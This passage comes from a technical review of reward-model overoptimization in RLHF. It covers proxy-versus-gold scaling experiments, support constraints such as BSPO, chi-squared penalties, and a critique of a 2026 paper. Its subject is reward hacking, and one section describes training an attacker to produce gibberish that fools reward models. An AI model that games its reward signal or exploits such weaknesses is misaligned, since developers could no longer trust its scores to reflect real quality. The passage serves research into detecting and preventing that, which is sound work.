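Gao and colleagues' gold model was the 6-billion-parameter reward model that OpenAI had built for InstructGPT. The starting policy, usually a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters, wrote pairs of answers to a broad range of instructions. In each pair, the researchers labeled the answer with the higher gold score as the better one. They made 100,000 of these comparisons and held out 10% for validation. On the rest, they trained proxies with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, then optimized against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model. Scores are shifted so that the starting policy averages 0, and one unit of gold score is one standard deviation.

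The experiment shows precisely how a policy optimized against an imperfect proxy departs from the gold model, but not whether the gold model's judgments are right. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation, since real labellers sometimes choose answers that only appear to match what they want. They also warn that reward models may be substantially correlated with each other. The experiment cannot detect mistakes that the proxy and gold models share.

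One example of the problem uses the question "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The table shows which of n answers a 12-million-parameter proxy scored highest.

| n | Chosen answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A muddle about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something for stirring or moving liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
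| 3,000 to 10,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

Once there are 30 answers to choose from, the proxy no longer selects the right one. But the gold model also ranks the pothole above the sponge, and most people would not. Gold scores on a single question vary erratically like this, and the curves below are smooth only because they average over many questions.

### Two curves

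Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the starting policy. Two simple formulas fit the averages, where a and b are positive constants that they fitted separately for each method and each proxy:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

Both curves rise to a peak and then fall. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b), and the reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1).

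For best-of-n, d = √(log n − (n − 1)/n). At n = 1,000, the KL divergence is 5.9 nats, so d is about 2.43. With illustrative values of a = 1 and b = 0.25, the gold score would peak at 1.00 near n = 150, then fall to 0.95 at n = 1,000 and 0.66 at n = 60,000.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the KL formula is only an upper bound. In their counterexample, a model can give only two answers, each half the time. Best-of-1,000 then almost always returns the better one, and the true divergence is 0.69 nats, while the formula gives 5.9. The formula is accurate when every answer is improbable. If no answer has a probability above δ, the formula is too high by at most 2n(n − 1)δ, which is 0.002 nats for n = 1,000 and δ of one in a billion. Long answers to open questions usually meet this condition, but an answer as short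 as "A sponge" may not.

Gao and colleagues chose both formulas by trying several forms, which is normally a reason for suspicion. But they chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and its prediction held when they extended the experiment to n = 60,000, about 10 nats. The reinforcement learning formula has no equally strong test, and it cannot be right near d = 0, where its slope is infinite. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy scores.

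Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to raise the gold score and to lower it through overoptimization. Best-of-n stays close to the starting policy, and its divergence grows only with log n. In reinforcement learning, each update starts from the previous one, and without a penalty the divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. The same KL divergence can therefore correspond to very different amounts of optimization. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL divergence is a poor way to compare methods, though it gives clean trends within one method. When they plotted gold score against proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

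### Size, data and the KL penalty

The gold score declined less with larger proxies. The constants a and b changed smoothly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, a hardly changed, so a larger proxy helped almost entirely by making b smaller. Because the constants changed smoothly, Gao and colleagues could predict the peak gold score for a proxy of a given size.

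More data also helped, but only above a threshold of about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, proxies of every size were barely better than guessing. The average validation loss was 0.686 with 2,000 comparisons and 0.655 with 8,000, compared with 0.693 for guessing. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times did not improve the gold score, so the proxies needed new comparisons and not just more training steps. Larger proxies did not pass the threshold much earlier than small ones, but this contradicted some of OpenAI's other internal results and may be a quirk of the set-up.

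A larger policy did not exploit the proxy faster than a smaller one. The policy with 6 billion parameters started from a higher gold score than the one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimization, but both policies' gold scores peaked at nearly the same KL divergence, with nearly the same gap between proxy and gold scores. This evidence comes from only two sizes, both small by current standards, and Gao and colleagues did not think their models were powerful enough to manipulate a proxy deliberately.

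The KL penalty result is the most relevant to offline remedies. Gao and colleagues ran reinforcement learning with several penalty weights and found that the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. The penalty made training settle at a shorter distance, but stopping unpenalized training at that distance would have given the same gold score. At any given distance, the penalized policies had higher proxy scores but no higher gold scores, so the gap between the two was wider. Gao and colleagues therefore set the penalty to zero in all their other experiments.

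This set-up is the most favourable one for treating the penalty as a way of staying near the data, since the starting policy wrote the labelled answers. Even so, the penalty only limited how far the policy moved and did not lead to better answers at that distance, whereas a pessimistic penalty is supposed to do both. The result is tentative, because Gao and colleagues suspect that it is particularly sensitive to the training settings. Their algorithm, PPO (proximal policy optimization), also limits how far each update can move the policy, and they do not know why this limit seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty.

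### Are unfamiliar answers to blame?

Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to failures of the proxy outside its training distribution. They did not test this but argue for it by elimination. Noise like that in the example of the 100 answers cannot make the gold score fall, because answers with higher proxy scores are still better on average. The gold score fell, so either the errors have some other shape or something besides noise contributed. Gao and colleagues expect the cause to be extrapolation, and they interpret the smaller b of larger proxies as a sign of greater robustness.

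If extrapolation error is to explain both curves, "out of distribution" has to mean something like "thinly covered by the training set". Best-of-n returns only answers from the starting policy, which also wrote the labelled answers, so nothing it returns lies outside the support. Some types of answer can still be very rare in the training set, which held 180,000 answers spread over many instructions. A type that the policy produces once in 60,000 attempts would appear in it about three times.

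Fresh labels would test the explanation. If the proxy fails because it has seen too few answers like those the optimized policy writes, then labelling some of those and training a new proxy should repair it. Gao and colleagues worked out what their formula implies for this procedure but did not run it. If k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, the gains add up to

$$k\cdot\frac{d}{k}\left(a - b\log\frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(a - b\log d + b\log k)$$

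Relabelling adds b·d·log k to the gold score. With the illustrative values a = 1, b = 0.5 and d = 5, the gold score is 0.98 after one round and 4.4 after four. This assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances add up.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran the experiment on a smaller scale in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. The gold reward model had 7 billion parameters, the policy had 410 million, and the proxies had 70 or 160 million. In each of four rounds, the latest policy wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, the gold model labelled them, and they trained a new proxy on the labels. In the first round, the gold score collapsed once the policy was about 200 nats from its starting point, and it ended below zero. By the fourth round, the score stayed positive at such distances, provided each round restarted the policy from the original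 model.

One variant separates the effect of fresh answers from that of more data. Each proxy learned only from the newest 1,000 comparisons, so the fourth had no more labels than the first, and the main difference was which policy had written the labelled answers. This variant still avoided the collapse. That is much better evidence for the extrapolation account than an argument by elimination, because labelling the latest policy's answers fixed most of the problem. But the variant had only four training runs, against eight for the others, and the models were very small. Gao and colleagues' proxies also learned almost nothing from fewer than 2,000 comparisons, so the first round, with 1,000, may have been unusually fragile.

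Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked better still, as expected with up to four times the data. Gains flattened after about three rounds, and every variant still showed some overoptimization after four. Wolf and colleagues also compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores, and in every round the two diverged again once the policy had moved far enough.

Wolf and colleagues' experiments supported Gao and colleagues' formula less well than the idea behind it. The formula assumes that each round continues from the policy where the last round stopped, because the distances add only in that case. This was the worst variant Wolf and colleagues tried. The policy overoptimized again in the second round and never recovered, and its average gold score was no higher than zero in the third and fourth. By then its answers had lost much of their variety, so further training had little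 variation to work with.

### How much optimization the labels can support

Gao and colleagues could not describe the effect of data as neatly as the effect of proxy size. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose a law for the effect of data. A developer can also use this law to decide how far to let a policy move for a given number of comparisons.

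In their model, every possible response has a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. A prompt makes each response relevant with probability p. Somebody collects M comparisons, choosing the pairs without knowing the rewards. The starting policy picks relevant responses without knowing the rewards either, so it earns μ on average. The new policy may use the comparisons but must stay within a KL divergence of K from the starting policy. Its average gain Δ over the starting policy then satisfies

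$$\Delta \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The proof bounds the gain twice, and the smaller bound applies. Start with K. A standard inequality limits how much any average can rise when a distribution moves by K nats, and for every t > 0 it gives

$$t\,\Delta \;\le\; K + \log \mathbb{E}_{\text{start}}\big[e^{t(R-\mu)}\big] \;\le\; K + \tfrac12 t^2\sigma^2$$

Here R is the reward of the chosen response. The last step holds because the starting policy's choice doesn't depend on the rewards, so its reward is a normal draw. Dividing by t and setting t = √(2K)/σ, which minimizes the bound, gives Δ ≤ σ√(2K).

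The bound from the data rests on counting. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses. Every other response still has an expected reward of μ, because rewards are independent and the comparisons contain no information about it. The policy can gain only by choosing well among the compared responses that suit the prompt, of which there are at most 2pM on average. Let Z be the largest value of R − μ among them, or 0 if all are negative. The gain is at most the average of Z, and

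$$e^{t\,\mathbb{E}[Z]} \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\big[e^{tZ}\big] \;\le\; 1 + 2pM\,e^{t^2\sigma^2/2} \;\le\; (1+2pM)\,e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}$$

Taking logarithms and again choosing the best t gives Δ ≤ σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

If there are 300,000 comparisons and one response in 100 suits a given prompt, about 6,000 compared responses are relevant to that prompt. Since log 6,001 is 8.7, the gain can be at most 4.17σ. A policy that moves only 5 nats can gain at most 3.16σ, which is less than the data allow. Moving further than 8.7 nats does not raise the limit, and ten times as many comparisons would raise it only to 4.69σ. Aouad and colleagues therefore advise letting K grow in step with log(pM).

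They also construct a policy whose gain comes within a factor of √2 of the upper bound as K and M grow. The construction picks about √(2M) responses and compares every pair, which reveals the full ranking. At realistic sizes the gap can be much wider. With 300,000 comparisons the construction ranks 774 responses, only about 8 of them suit a given prompt, and the best of those is worth about 1.4σ. A similar result holds when the label noise follows the Bradley-Terry model.

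In this theory, the reward of an uncompared response is unknown, like that of an unlogged action in offline reinforcement learning, but the two are estimated differently. The proxy in their construction gives every response its average reward given the data, so an uncompared response gets exactly μ and is not overrated. With such a proxy, the expected gold reward equals the expected proxy reward under any policy, so optimizing harder never does harm. The theorem therefore allows for a plateau in gold reward but does not explain a fall. The fall that Gao and colleagues measured requires a proxy that rates some poorly covered responses far above their gold reward, as the robot arm's critic overrated the full-force grip.

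A neural reward model generalizes to responses it has never seen instead of returning the average. This can produce gains that the theorem rules out and errors that its ideal proxy never makes. Aouad and colleagues' experiments depend entirely on this generalization. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and the proxies had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. A chat model with 4 billion parameters wrote 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, which gave 300 pairs per prompt and up to 300,000 comparisons. They then tested the proxies on 128 different prompts, with 8,192 answers each. Almost certainly, none of these test answers had appeared in any comparison, so the theorem, read literally, would allow no gain on them.

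The proxies produced gains, and the peak gold score over all tested values of n grew with the number of comparisons, M, much as the formula suggests. For the smallest proxy with best-of-n, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in that peak, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. With exact labels, the √(log M) fit explained at least 97% for all three proxy sizes. Aouad and colleagues tested noisy labels, a third of which differed from the exact ones, only with the two smaller proxies, where the fit explained about 95% to 96%.

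These data clearly show logarithmic growth, but they barely distinguish log M from its square root. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, a graph of one against the other is almost a straight line. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted about as well as its square root (99.0%), and slightly better with noisy labels. Statistical tests did favour the square root for the two larger proxies with exact labels. Each fit also had a free slope and intercept, so none of them tests the theorem's constants or its p, which Aouad and colleagues describe as a stylized measure of how well comparisons carry over between prompts.

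They also increased M by adding prompts, always with 300 comparisons each. So they measured how much a reward model learns about new prompts from a wider range of old ones, which the theory represents with the single number p. The regularity is useful to a developer who wants to predict the benefit of more labels, but it is weak confirmation of the proof. Gold scores within a prompt also were not normally distributed, at least for the four prompts they plotted.

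Aouad and colleagues used best-of-n and *exponential tilting* instead of training a policy. Exponential tilting imitates reinforcement learning with a KL penalty by reweighting the 8,192 sampled answers in favour of high proxy scores. Both methods use only answers sampled from the starting model, so the experiments give no information about text that the starting model would never write.

### High scores for gibberish

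In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) deliberately searched for nonsense text that a reward model would score highly. A language model outputs a list of numbers, each of which stands for a token in its vocabulary. The researchers let an attacking model write ordinary answers, then turned them into nonsense by decoding the numbers with the wrong vocabulary. They used either another model's vocabulary or the attacker's own, shuffled once and then kept fixed. The target reward model scored the nonsense, and reinforcement learning trained the attacker to raise that score, without the KL penalty.

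The attacks targeted two 8-billion-parameter reward models, one built on Llama and one on Qwen. The Llama version ranked first on RewardBench 2, a public benchmark for reward models. The test used 100 prompts with eight responses each. An attack succeeded when a gibberish response scored higher than GPT-5's answer to the same prompt.

| Text | Llama: average score | Llama: success rate | Qwen: average score | Qwen: success rate |
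|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | 17.48 | n/a | 8.12 | n/a |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% | −7.94 | 1.0% |
| Gibberish, other model's vocabulary | 33.64 | 97.6% | 16.86 | 97.9% |
| Gibberish, shuffled vocabulary | 43.78 | 100% | 14.81 | 92.9% |

One prompt asked for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog. GPT-5's story scored 30.63 with the Llama reward model, while a string of repeated programming terms, punctuation and fragments of several languages scored 43.75.

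Both reward models usually give unfamiliar text, such as random tokens, very low scores. Before training, for example, the shuffled text averaged −18.15 and beat GPT-5 about 1% of the time. But an optimizer can find the exceptions, which the models overrate. These errors can depend on long, specific patterns. When Zhang and colleagues cut the other-vocabulary texts from 2,048 tokens to 1,792, the average Llama score fell from above 30 to about 7.

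Kwa and colleagues had found nothing comparable when they searched for high-scoring text with Starling 7B-alpha. They changed one text token by token, while Zhang and colleagues trained a model on 10,000 prompts, and the reward models also differ. Still, the newer result shows that a failed search is poor evidence that a reward model has no such errors. This is also a concern for the gold-reward design, because a gold model is itself a neural reward model and its scores on text like this may be worthless.

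### Does ordinary training reach such text?

A KL penalty would not necessarily prevent it. Beirami and colleagues give the policy that maximizes reward minus a KL penalty of weight β. It writes each response with a probability proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\;e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$$

Suppose the starting model gives a gibberish text a log-probability of −10,000, or about −5 nats for each of 2,048 tokens. Suppose also that the text scores 26.3 points above ordinary answers, the average margin of the shuffled-vocabulary texts over GPT-5 on the Llama reward model. Its probability relative to ordinary answers is roughly e^(26.3/β − 10,000), so it becomes more likely than they are once the weight β falls below about 0.0026. Wolf and colleagues used a smaller weight, 0.0001, though the comparison is rough because reward scales differ between models.

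The ideal policy under such a penalty could therefore be one that writes nonsense. Training is unlikely to find it, because reinforcement learning raises the probability of responses that the policy has written, and no run will sample a text with a log-probability of −10,000. Small steps towards nonsense would mostly lower the score, since half-garbled text probably scores badly, as the random tokens did. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by making every response gibberish from the start, so their attacker could not get high scores from ordinary answers.

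Accounts of ordinary training describe milder drift. A survey, *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), warns in general terms, without an experiment, that optimizing an imperfect reward model can produce nonsensical text, and recommends the KL penalty as a guard. *SuperHF* (2023), which fine-tunes a model through repeated supervised learning, found in experiments that without a KL penalty the model reached its highest rewards by giving nearly the same reply every time. With a KL weight of 0.35, the model earned slightly less reward, and its replies stayed almost as varied as the original model's.

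*Kevin* (2025), a project that used reinforcement learning to train a model to write CUDA kernels, which are programs for graphics processors, did produce nonsense. Its developers attributed the repetitive, meaningless outputs to unstable training. A KL penalty of weight 0.001 made the reward level off early, so they instead fixed the problem by strictly limiting the size of each update. This is weak evidence that a policy was exploiting its score, because an unstable run can produce nonsense that earns no reward. Gao and colleagues also report policies that wrote very long answers when people would have preferred short ones, as in the text-length example. Replies that are too long, or the same for every prompt, are unusual for the starting model, but it can still easily produce them.

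## Experiments with support constraints on language models

Batch-constrained Q-learning and BEAR keep a robot's policy to actions that the logged data covers. The nearest equivalent for language models is the KL penalty, which keeps a policy near its starting model. Ackermann and colleagues give the usual justification, that the penalty also keeps the policy near the reward model's training data. This is right in their setting, because the starting model wrote all the labelled responses. When the labelled responses come from elsewhere, staying near the starting model need not keep the policy near that data.

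### Near the starting model or inside the data

Suppose the starting model uses headings in one answer out of 1,000, while a third of the labelled answers have headings. A policy that always uses headings, and is otherwise unchanged, has a KL divergence of 6.9 nats from the starting model but only about 1.1 nats from the labelled data. The reward model was trained on many answers with headings and can probably score them accurately, but a penalty on KL from the starting model discourages them.

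The penalty can also be too weak to keep the policy near the labelled data. Suppose the starting model ends a fifth of its answers with a question to the user, and no labelled answer does. A policy that always ends with a question has a KL divergence of only 1.6 nats from the starting model, so the penalty does little to stop it, although the reward model was trained on no answers that end this way.

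A penalty strong enough to exclude answers that the labels don't cover also rules out good answers that they do cover. Dai and colleagues therefore argue that a constraint should follow the reward model's training data, and they built a method that does so.

### Behaviour-supported policy optimization

The method is called behaviour-supported policy optimization, or BSPO. It treats each token as an action, and the prompt plus the tokens written so far as the state. The behaviour policy is the distribution of the next token in the reward model's training data. Training works as follows:

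1. The developers train a model with two outputs, a score for the whole response and a prediction of the next token. An ordinary reward model discards the layer that predicts tokens, but this one keeps it and learns to predict the text of the labelled responses as well as people's choices between them.
2. The policy writes responses, and the scoring model rates each one. It also estimates how probable each token was under the behaviour policy.
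3. A critic learns the value of each partial response. Wherever the policy wrote a token that the behaviour policy would not write, the critic's target is a fixed, very low value.
4. PPO updates the policy using this critic.

In the third step, the critic's target for token a in state s is

$$\begin{cases} r+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi}\big[Q(s',a')\big] & \text{if } \pi_\beta(a\mid s)>0\\[2pt] Q_{\min} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

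Here π_β is the behaviour policy, and Q_min is a lower bound on the values the policy could actually get. The first line is the ordinary target.

Suppose that at some point in an answer the policy samples a supported token 90% of the time, which leads to a score of 2, and an unsupported token 10% of the time, which leads to an answer that the reward model overrates at 5. An ordinary critic gives the unsupported token the higher value, so training makes it more common. BSPO gives it a value of −15, the setting in the experiments. Ignoring the discount factor, the value of the preceding token is then 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × (−15) = 0.3, compared with 2.3 under an ordinary critic. Once the policy stops sampling the unsupported token, the preceding token's value rises to 2, the same value an ordinary critic would give it for that policy.

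Bootstrapping spreads a deliberate warning back to earlier tokens here, just as it spread the robot arm's false value of 1.4 back to earlier actions. The rule is close to the one BEAR was meant to approximate. BEAR had to approximate it because nobody knew the probabilities of the operators' actions, but a language model can estimate the probability of each token directly.

Dai and colleagues prove that if the critic is exact, each update keeps the policy within the support and improves it, until it reaches the best supported policy according to the proxy reward the critic learns from. The theorem therefore protects against errors on unsupported responses but not on supported ones.

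### How accurate the proxy is on supported responses

The method makes sense only if the proxy reward model is worse at judging unsupported responses. To test this, Dai and colleagues ran ordinary PPO and collected every response the policy wrote during training. They counted a response as unsupported if it contained even one unsupported token. They then paired each response with the starting model's answer to the same prompt and checked how often the proxy and the gold model ranked the pair the same way, which would be 50% of the time by chance.

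| PPO run | Supported responses | Unsupported responses |
|---|---|---|
| First | 75.91% | 58.10% |
| Second | 71.56% | 62.25% |
| Third | 74.81% | 59.01% |

In all three runs, the proxy was 9 to 18 percentage points less accurate on unsupported responses than on supported ones, where it was about as accurate as on held-out test data. The share of unsupported responses also rose during training. This is the most direct test of the comparison with offline reinforcement learning among the experiments on language models, and the result fits extrapolation error well.

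Other explanations could account for part of the gap. PPO raises the proxy's scores for the policy's own answers, so late in training the proxy will score the new answer above the old one almost every time. Its accuracy is then roughly the share of pairs in which the gold model also scores the new answer higher. If the answers got worse for some other reason, such as errors in the proxy's scores for familiar answers, accuracy would fall in the same way, and most among late responses, which are more often unsupported.

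Length could matter too. If each token has a 0.1% chance of being unsupported, an answer of 100 tokens has a 10% chance of containing one and an answer of 300 tokens has a 26% chance. The unpenalized policy's answers grew towards the maximum length during training, so the "unsupported" label may partly reflect length. The gold model is another concern because it was trained on UltraFeedback, the same public dataset as the proxies. Where the proxy has no data, the gold model may have little, so some of the disagreements may be the gold model's mistakes.

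### What counts as zero probability

The behaviour policy is a language model that gives every token a nonzero probability, so BSPO sets a threshold and counts a token as unsupported if its estimated probability is 0.0001 or less.

Dai and colleagues tried five thresholds, from 0.001 down to 0.0000001. The middle three worked about equally well, while the gold reward rose more slowly at the highest and lowest. Dai and colleagues suggest that the highest threshold rejects tokens that occur in the data and the lowest allows tokens that do not. The middle three span a hundredfold range, which is reassuring because a developer without a gold model could not easily tune the threshold.

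A token threshold is still a loose test of whether the data covers a whole answer. An answer of 200 tokens, each with a probability of 0.001, passes at every step, although its total probability is 10⁻⁶⁰⁰ and the labelled data almost certainly contains nothing like it. An ordinary answer that mentions an unusual surname may fail because of one token. The estimated probabilities also depend on what the model learned before it saw any preference data, so a phrase may get a high probability even when no labelled response contains anything similar.

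### Results against other methods

The main experiments used a gold model with 8 billion parameters, Alpaca-7B as the policy, and three proxies with 774 million, 1.1 billion and 2.7 billion parameters. Each proxy learned from 30,000 comparisons labelled by the gold model. Dai and colleagues compared BSPO with PPO without a penalty, PPO with a KL penalty, two methods that combine several reward models, and *constrained PPO*, which is meant to keep the proxy score at the level where the gold score had peaked in earlier runs.

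With all three proxies, BSPO's gold reward rose steadily and ended higher than any other method's. Most of the other methods overoptimized. Constrained PPO kept the proxy score near its target, but the gold reward kept changing, so a fixed proxy score did not reliably mark where gold reward began to decline.

The number of unsupported tokens per answer rose sharply with the methods that overoptimized and stayed low with BSPO. This is better causal evidence than the accuracy figures because BSPO intervened on unsupported tokens and the decline disappeared. BSPO's answers were also moderately long, although nothing in the method controls length. PPO's answers approached the maximum length without a penalty and were shorter with a KL penalty.

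When the weight of the KL penalty was varied, policies trained with the penalty overoptimized at KL divergences where BSPO's gold reward was still rising. Gao and colleagues had found that the gold score depended only on the distance from the starting policy, whatever the penalty's weight. BSPO's result shows that policies at the same distance can have very different gold scores if they have moved in different directions. BSPO's advantage over the KL penalty may depend on the data. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, the starting policy had written the labelled answers, while in the BSPO experiment they came from a public dataset, so the region near the starting policy and the region covered by the labelled data had more room to differ.

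Dai and colleagues also ran a test without a gold model, in which GPT-4o chose between answers in place of human judges. The table shows how often each trained policy's answer beat the starting model's.

| Method | After 79 steps | After 158 steps |
|---|---|---|
| PPO without a penalty | 50.8% | 46.8% |
| Lowest score from several reward models | 53.2% | 51.8% |
| BSPO | 57.5% | 61.5% |

PPO got worse with further training while BSPO improved. This makes it less likely that BSPO's gains came from a quirk of the gold model, although GPT-4o may share some of that model's biases. The test did not include the KL penalty. BSPO also kept improving when 15% of the proxy's labels were noisy and when a smaller dataset made the other methods overoptimize sooner.

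Dai and colleagues say the method does not cover cases where the reward model learned people's preferences badly, or where a prompt is unlike any in the reward data and so may have no supported answer.

### A penalty that grows with the density ratio

A developer can also keep the usual reference policy and penalize departures from it more heavily. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the KL penalty is too weak to prevent overoptimization and propose the chi-squared divergence instead. They assume that the reference policy generated the labelled responses, in which case distance from it measures how well the data covers a policy.

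Their method modifies *direct preference optimization*, or DPO, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO uses the formula in the previous section for the best policy under a KL penalty of weight β. Taking logarithms gives the reward in terms of the policy:

$$R(x,y)=\beta\log z+\text{constant},\qquad z=\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The constant is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula. DPO can therefore replace the reward with β log z and adjust the language model until the formula fits people's choices.

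In chi-squared preference optimization, Huang and colleagues replace log z with z + log z, which corresponds to penalizing the chi-squared and KL divergences together. The change limits how far the policy can favour any one response. If rewards lie between 0 and R, the density ratio of the best policy can reach about e^(R/β) under the KL penalty but only about 1 + R/β under the combined penalty. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, these ratios are about 22,000 and 11.

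The difference matters for the gibberish that reward models overrate. In the previous section's example, the policy came to favour a gibberish text once the weight of the KL penalty fell below about 0.0026. With a combined penalty of that weight, the policy could write the text at most about 10,000 times as often as the starting model does, which in practice is still never.

Huang and colleagues illustrate the danger of a weak penalty with a prompt that has four possible responses. In the version below, the developers have 100 comparisons sampled from the starting policy. There is a 13% chance that neither of the two rare responses, B and C, appears in any of them. If neither appears, the data fits two reward functions equally well, one in which B is best and one in which C is. Suppose B is best but the method settles on C, and β is 0.1.

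| Response | True reward | Learned reward | Starting policy | DPO | Chi-squared method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 40% | 93% |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0.5% | 0% | 0% |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0.5% | 60% | 3% |
| D | 0 | 0 | 49% | 0.3% | 4% |
| Average true reward | | | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.47 |

DPO ends up worse than the starting policy because it gives 60% probability to C, a response that is not in the data. It also lowers the probability of A and D, the two responses in the data. Huang and colleagues note that other researchers have seen DPO lower the probability of both preferred and rejected answers. The chi-squared method uses the same wrong reward but gives C only 3%.

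Part of DPO's shortfall here comes from the choice of β. DPO reaches 0.42 at its best β, about 0.22, while the chi-squared method reaches 0.48 at its best β, about 0.07. Huang and colleagues use a more elaborate construction to show that DPO can fail at every β.

Their main theorem compares the learned policy with any other policy π*. With n comparisons, the learned policy falls short by at most a constant times

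$$\sqrt{\frac{\big(1+\chi^2(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\big)\,\log N}{n}}$$

where N is the number of policies the method chooses among. As in the pessimism theorem, only the policy used for comparison has to be well covered. DPO's guarantee depends on the worst-covered policy it could have chosen.

The theorem's constant includes a factor of e^(2R), which is 7.4 for R = 1 but 22,000 for R = 5. The theorem also requires the best policy under the combined penalty to be among those available, and the most favourable β depends on quantities the developer does not know. Chi-squared may have little practical advantage over KL, since Laidlaw and colleagues found almost no difference between the two penalties in their language model task. Kwa and colleagues' result on heavy-tailed scores supports preferring chi-squared, but only for reward models with heavy-tailed errors.

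DPO does not use a reward model to score newly written answers. Dai and colleagues found that DPO beat unpenalized PPO in 62% of comparisons but lost to BSPO in 74%. They attribute the loss to DPO's inability to try new answers. If they are right, a language model learns better by writing new answers within the region the labels cover than by learning only from the labelled answers.

### A report that conservative training backfired

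*Pessimism's Paradox* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) reports that offline DPO checkpoints that stayed closer to their reference policy exploited the reward model more when training continued with reinforcement learning. Developers who train in these two stages would expect such checkpoints to exploit it less.

The experiments started with Qwen3-14B, trained with DPO on UltraFeedback at β values of 0.310, 1.000 and 2.379. Higher values keep the policy closer to its reference. Each checkpoint was then trained further on GSM8K, a dataset of school math problems, using the average score of three smaller reward models as the proxy. The true reward was the share of exactly correct answers.

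They measure damage by summing what they call the Goodhart gap over training, counting it only when it is positive. The gap is the proxy reward minus the true reward, after dividing each by the size of its starting value. The totals were 31.1, 43.0 and 145.8, increasing with β. They propose that conservative training reduces the variety of the policy's answers, that the narrower answers fall where the reward models are uncertain, and that further training exploits that uncertainty.

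The evidence for the increase is thin because it rests on three points. Three points in random order would rise with β one time in six, yet Sahoo and colleagues report a perfect rank correlation with p < 0.05. They also fit a three-parameter curve to these points, and acknowledge that it fits exactly by construction. Their results table lists the onset of hacking only as "latest", "middle" and "earliest".

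The damage measure is hard to compare across runs because it scales each change by the run's starting score. A proxy score that rises from 0.5 to 1.5 adds 2 to the gap, while one that rises from 2 to 3 adds 0.5. The gap was also mostly negative, which by definition means that the true reward grew more than the proxy, relative to their starting values. Sahoo and colleagues interpret the negative gap as a sign that the proxy overestimates performance, which is backwards.

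In the run with the lowest β, the gap fell as low as −3 million. The most likely cause is division by a number close to zero. The denominator includes a constant of about 0.00000012 to prevent division by zero, so if a policy got no problems right in the first evaluation and 36% right in a later one, its normalized accuracy would jump from 0 to about 3 million. The improving run would then have a large negative gap, which would count as zero in the damage measure.

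The measurements do not support the proposed explanation either. Entropy, a measure of how varied a model's next tokens are, was between about 0.81 and 0.82 for all three checkpoints. It changed by less than 0.005 during the later training, and in the most conservative policy it rose. The most conservative policy's answers were also closer to the reward models' training data than the least conservative policy's (an average distance of 0.163 compared with 0.175). The usual argument for conservatism predicts this, but the paper's conclusion describes the answers as moving out of the training distribution. The reward models did disagree more as β rose, from 1.80 to 2.09, but because the answers were closer to the data, the increase needs a different explanation.

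Sahoo and colleagues also state a proposition that entropy never increases as β rises. In their proof, they derive the reverse, that entropy never decreases as β rises, and present it as confirmation. The derivation leaves out a term for the reference policy, so it holds only if the reference policy gives every response the same probability. In general, entropy can rise or fall as β rises. If the reference policy gives one answer 99% of the time and people prefer a rarer one, lowering β makes the answers first more varied, then less.

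The experiment also does not isolate the effect of offline training, because the three runs differ in both phases. The penalty during the later reinforcement learning is proportional to the same β and holds each policy near its own DPO checkpoint. A stronger penalty in this second phase could widen the gap by slowing gains in accuracy. The reward models were also trained on general preference data but used to score mathematics, which is the problem of unfamiliar prompts that BSPO leaves open. A clearer test would vary β only in the offline phase, repeat each run several times, and report the proxy score and the accuracy without dividing either by its starting value.

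## Experiments with ensembles, uncertainty penalties and pessimistic rewards

A support constraint limits what the policy may write, while pessimistic methods lower the scores where data is sparse. Conservative Q-learning does this with a critic, and MOPO does it with a learned simulator. The pessimism theorem assumes a penalty at least as large as the score's error. Developers cannot observe that error, so each method substitutes something measurable, such as the disagreement between several reward models or the distance of a new answer from familiar ones.

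### Five reward models with one pretrained base

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained an *ensemble*, a set of models that learn the same task, and measured uncertainty by the spread of their scores. The five reward models started from the same pretrained language model and learned from the same comparisons. They differed only in random seed, which changed the initial output layer and the order of the data.

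The experiments compared three ways to combine the ensemble's scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus λ times the variance. The table applies these rules, with λ = 0.5, to three invented answers.

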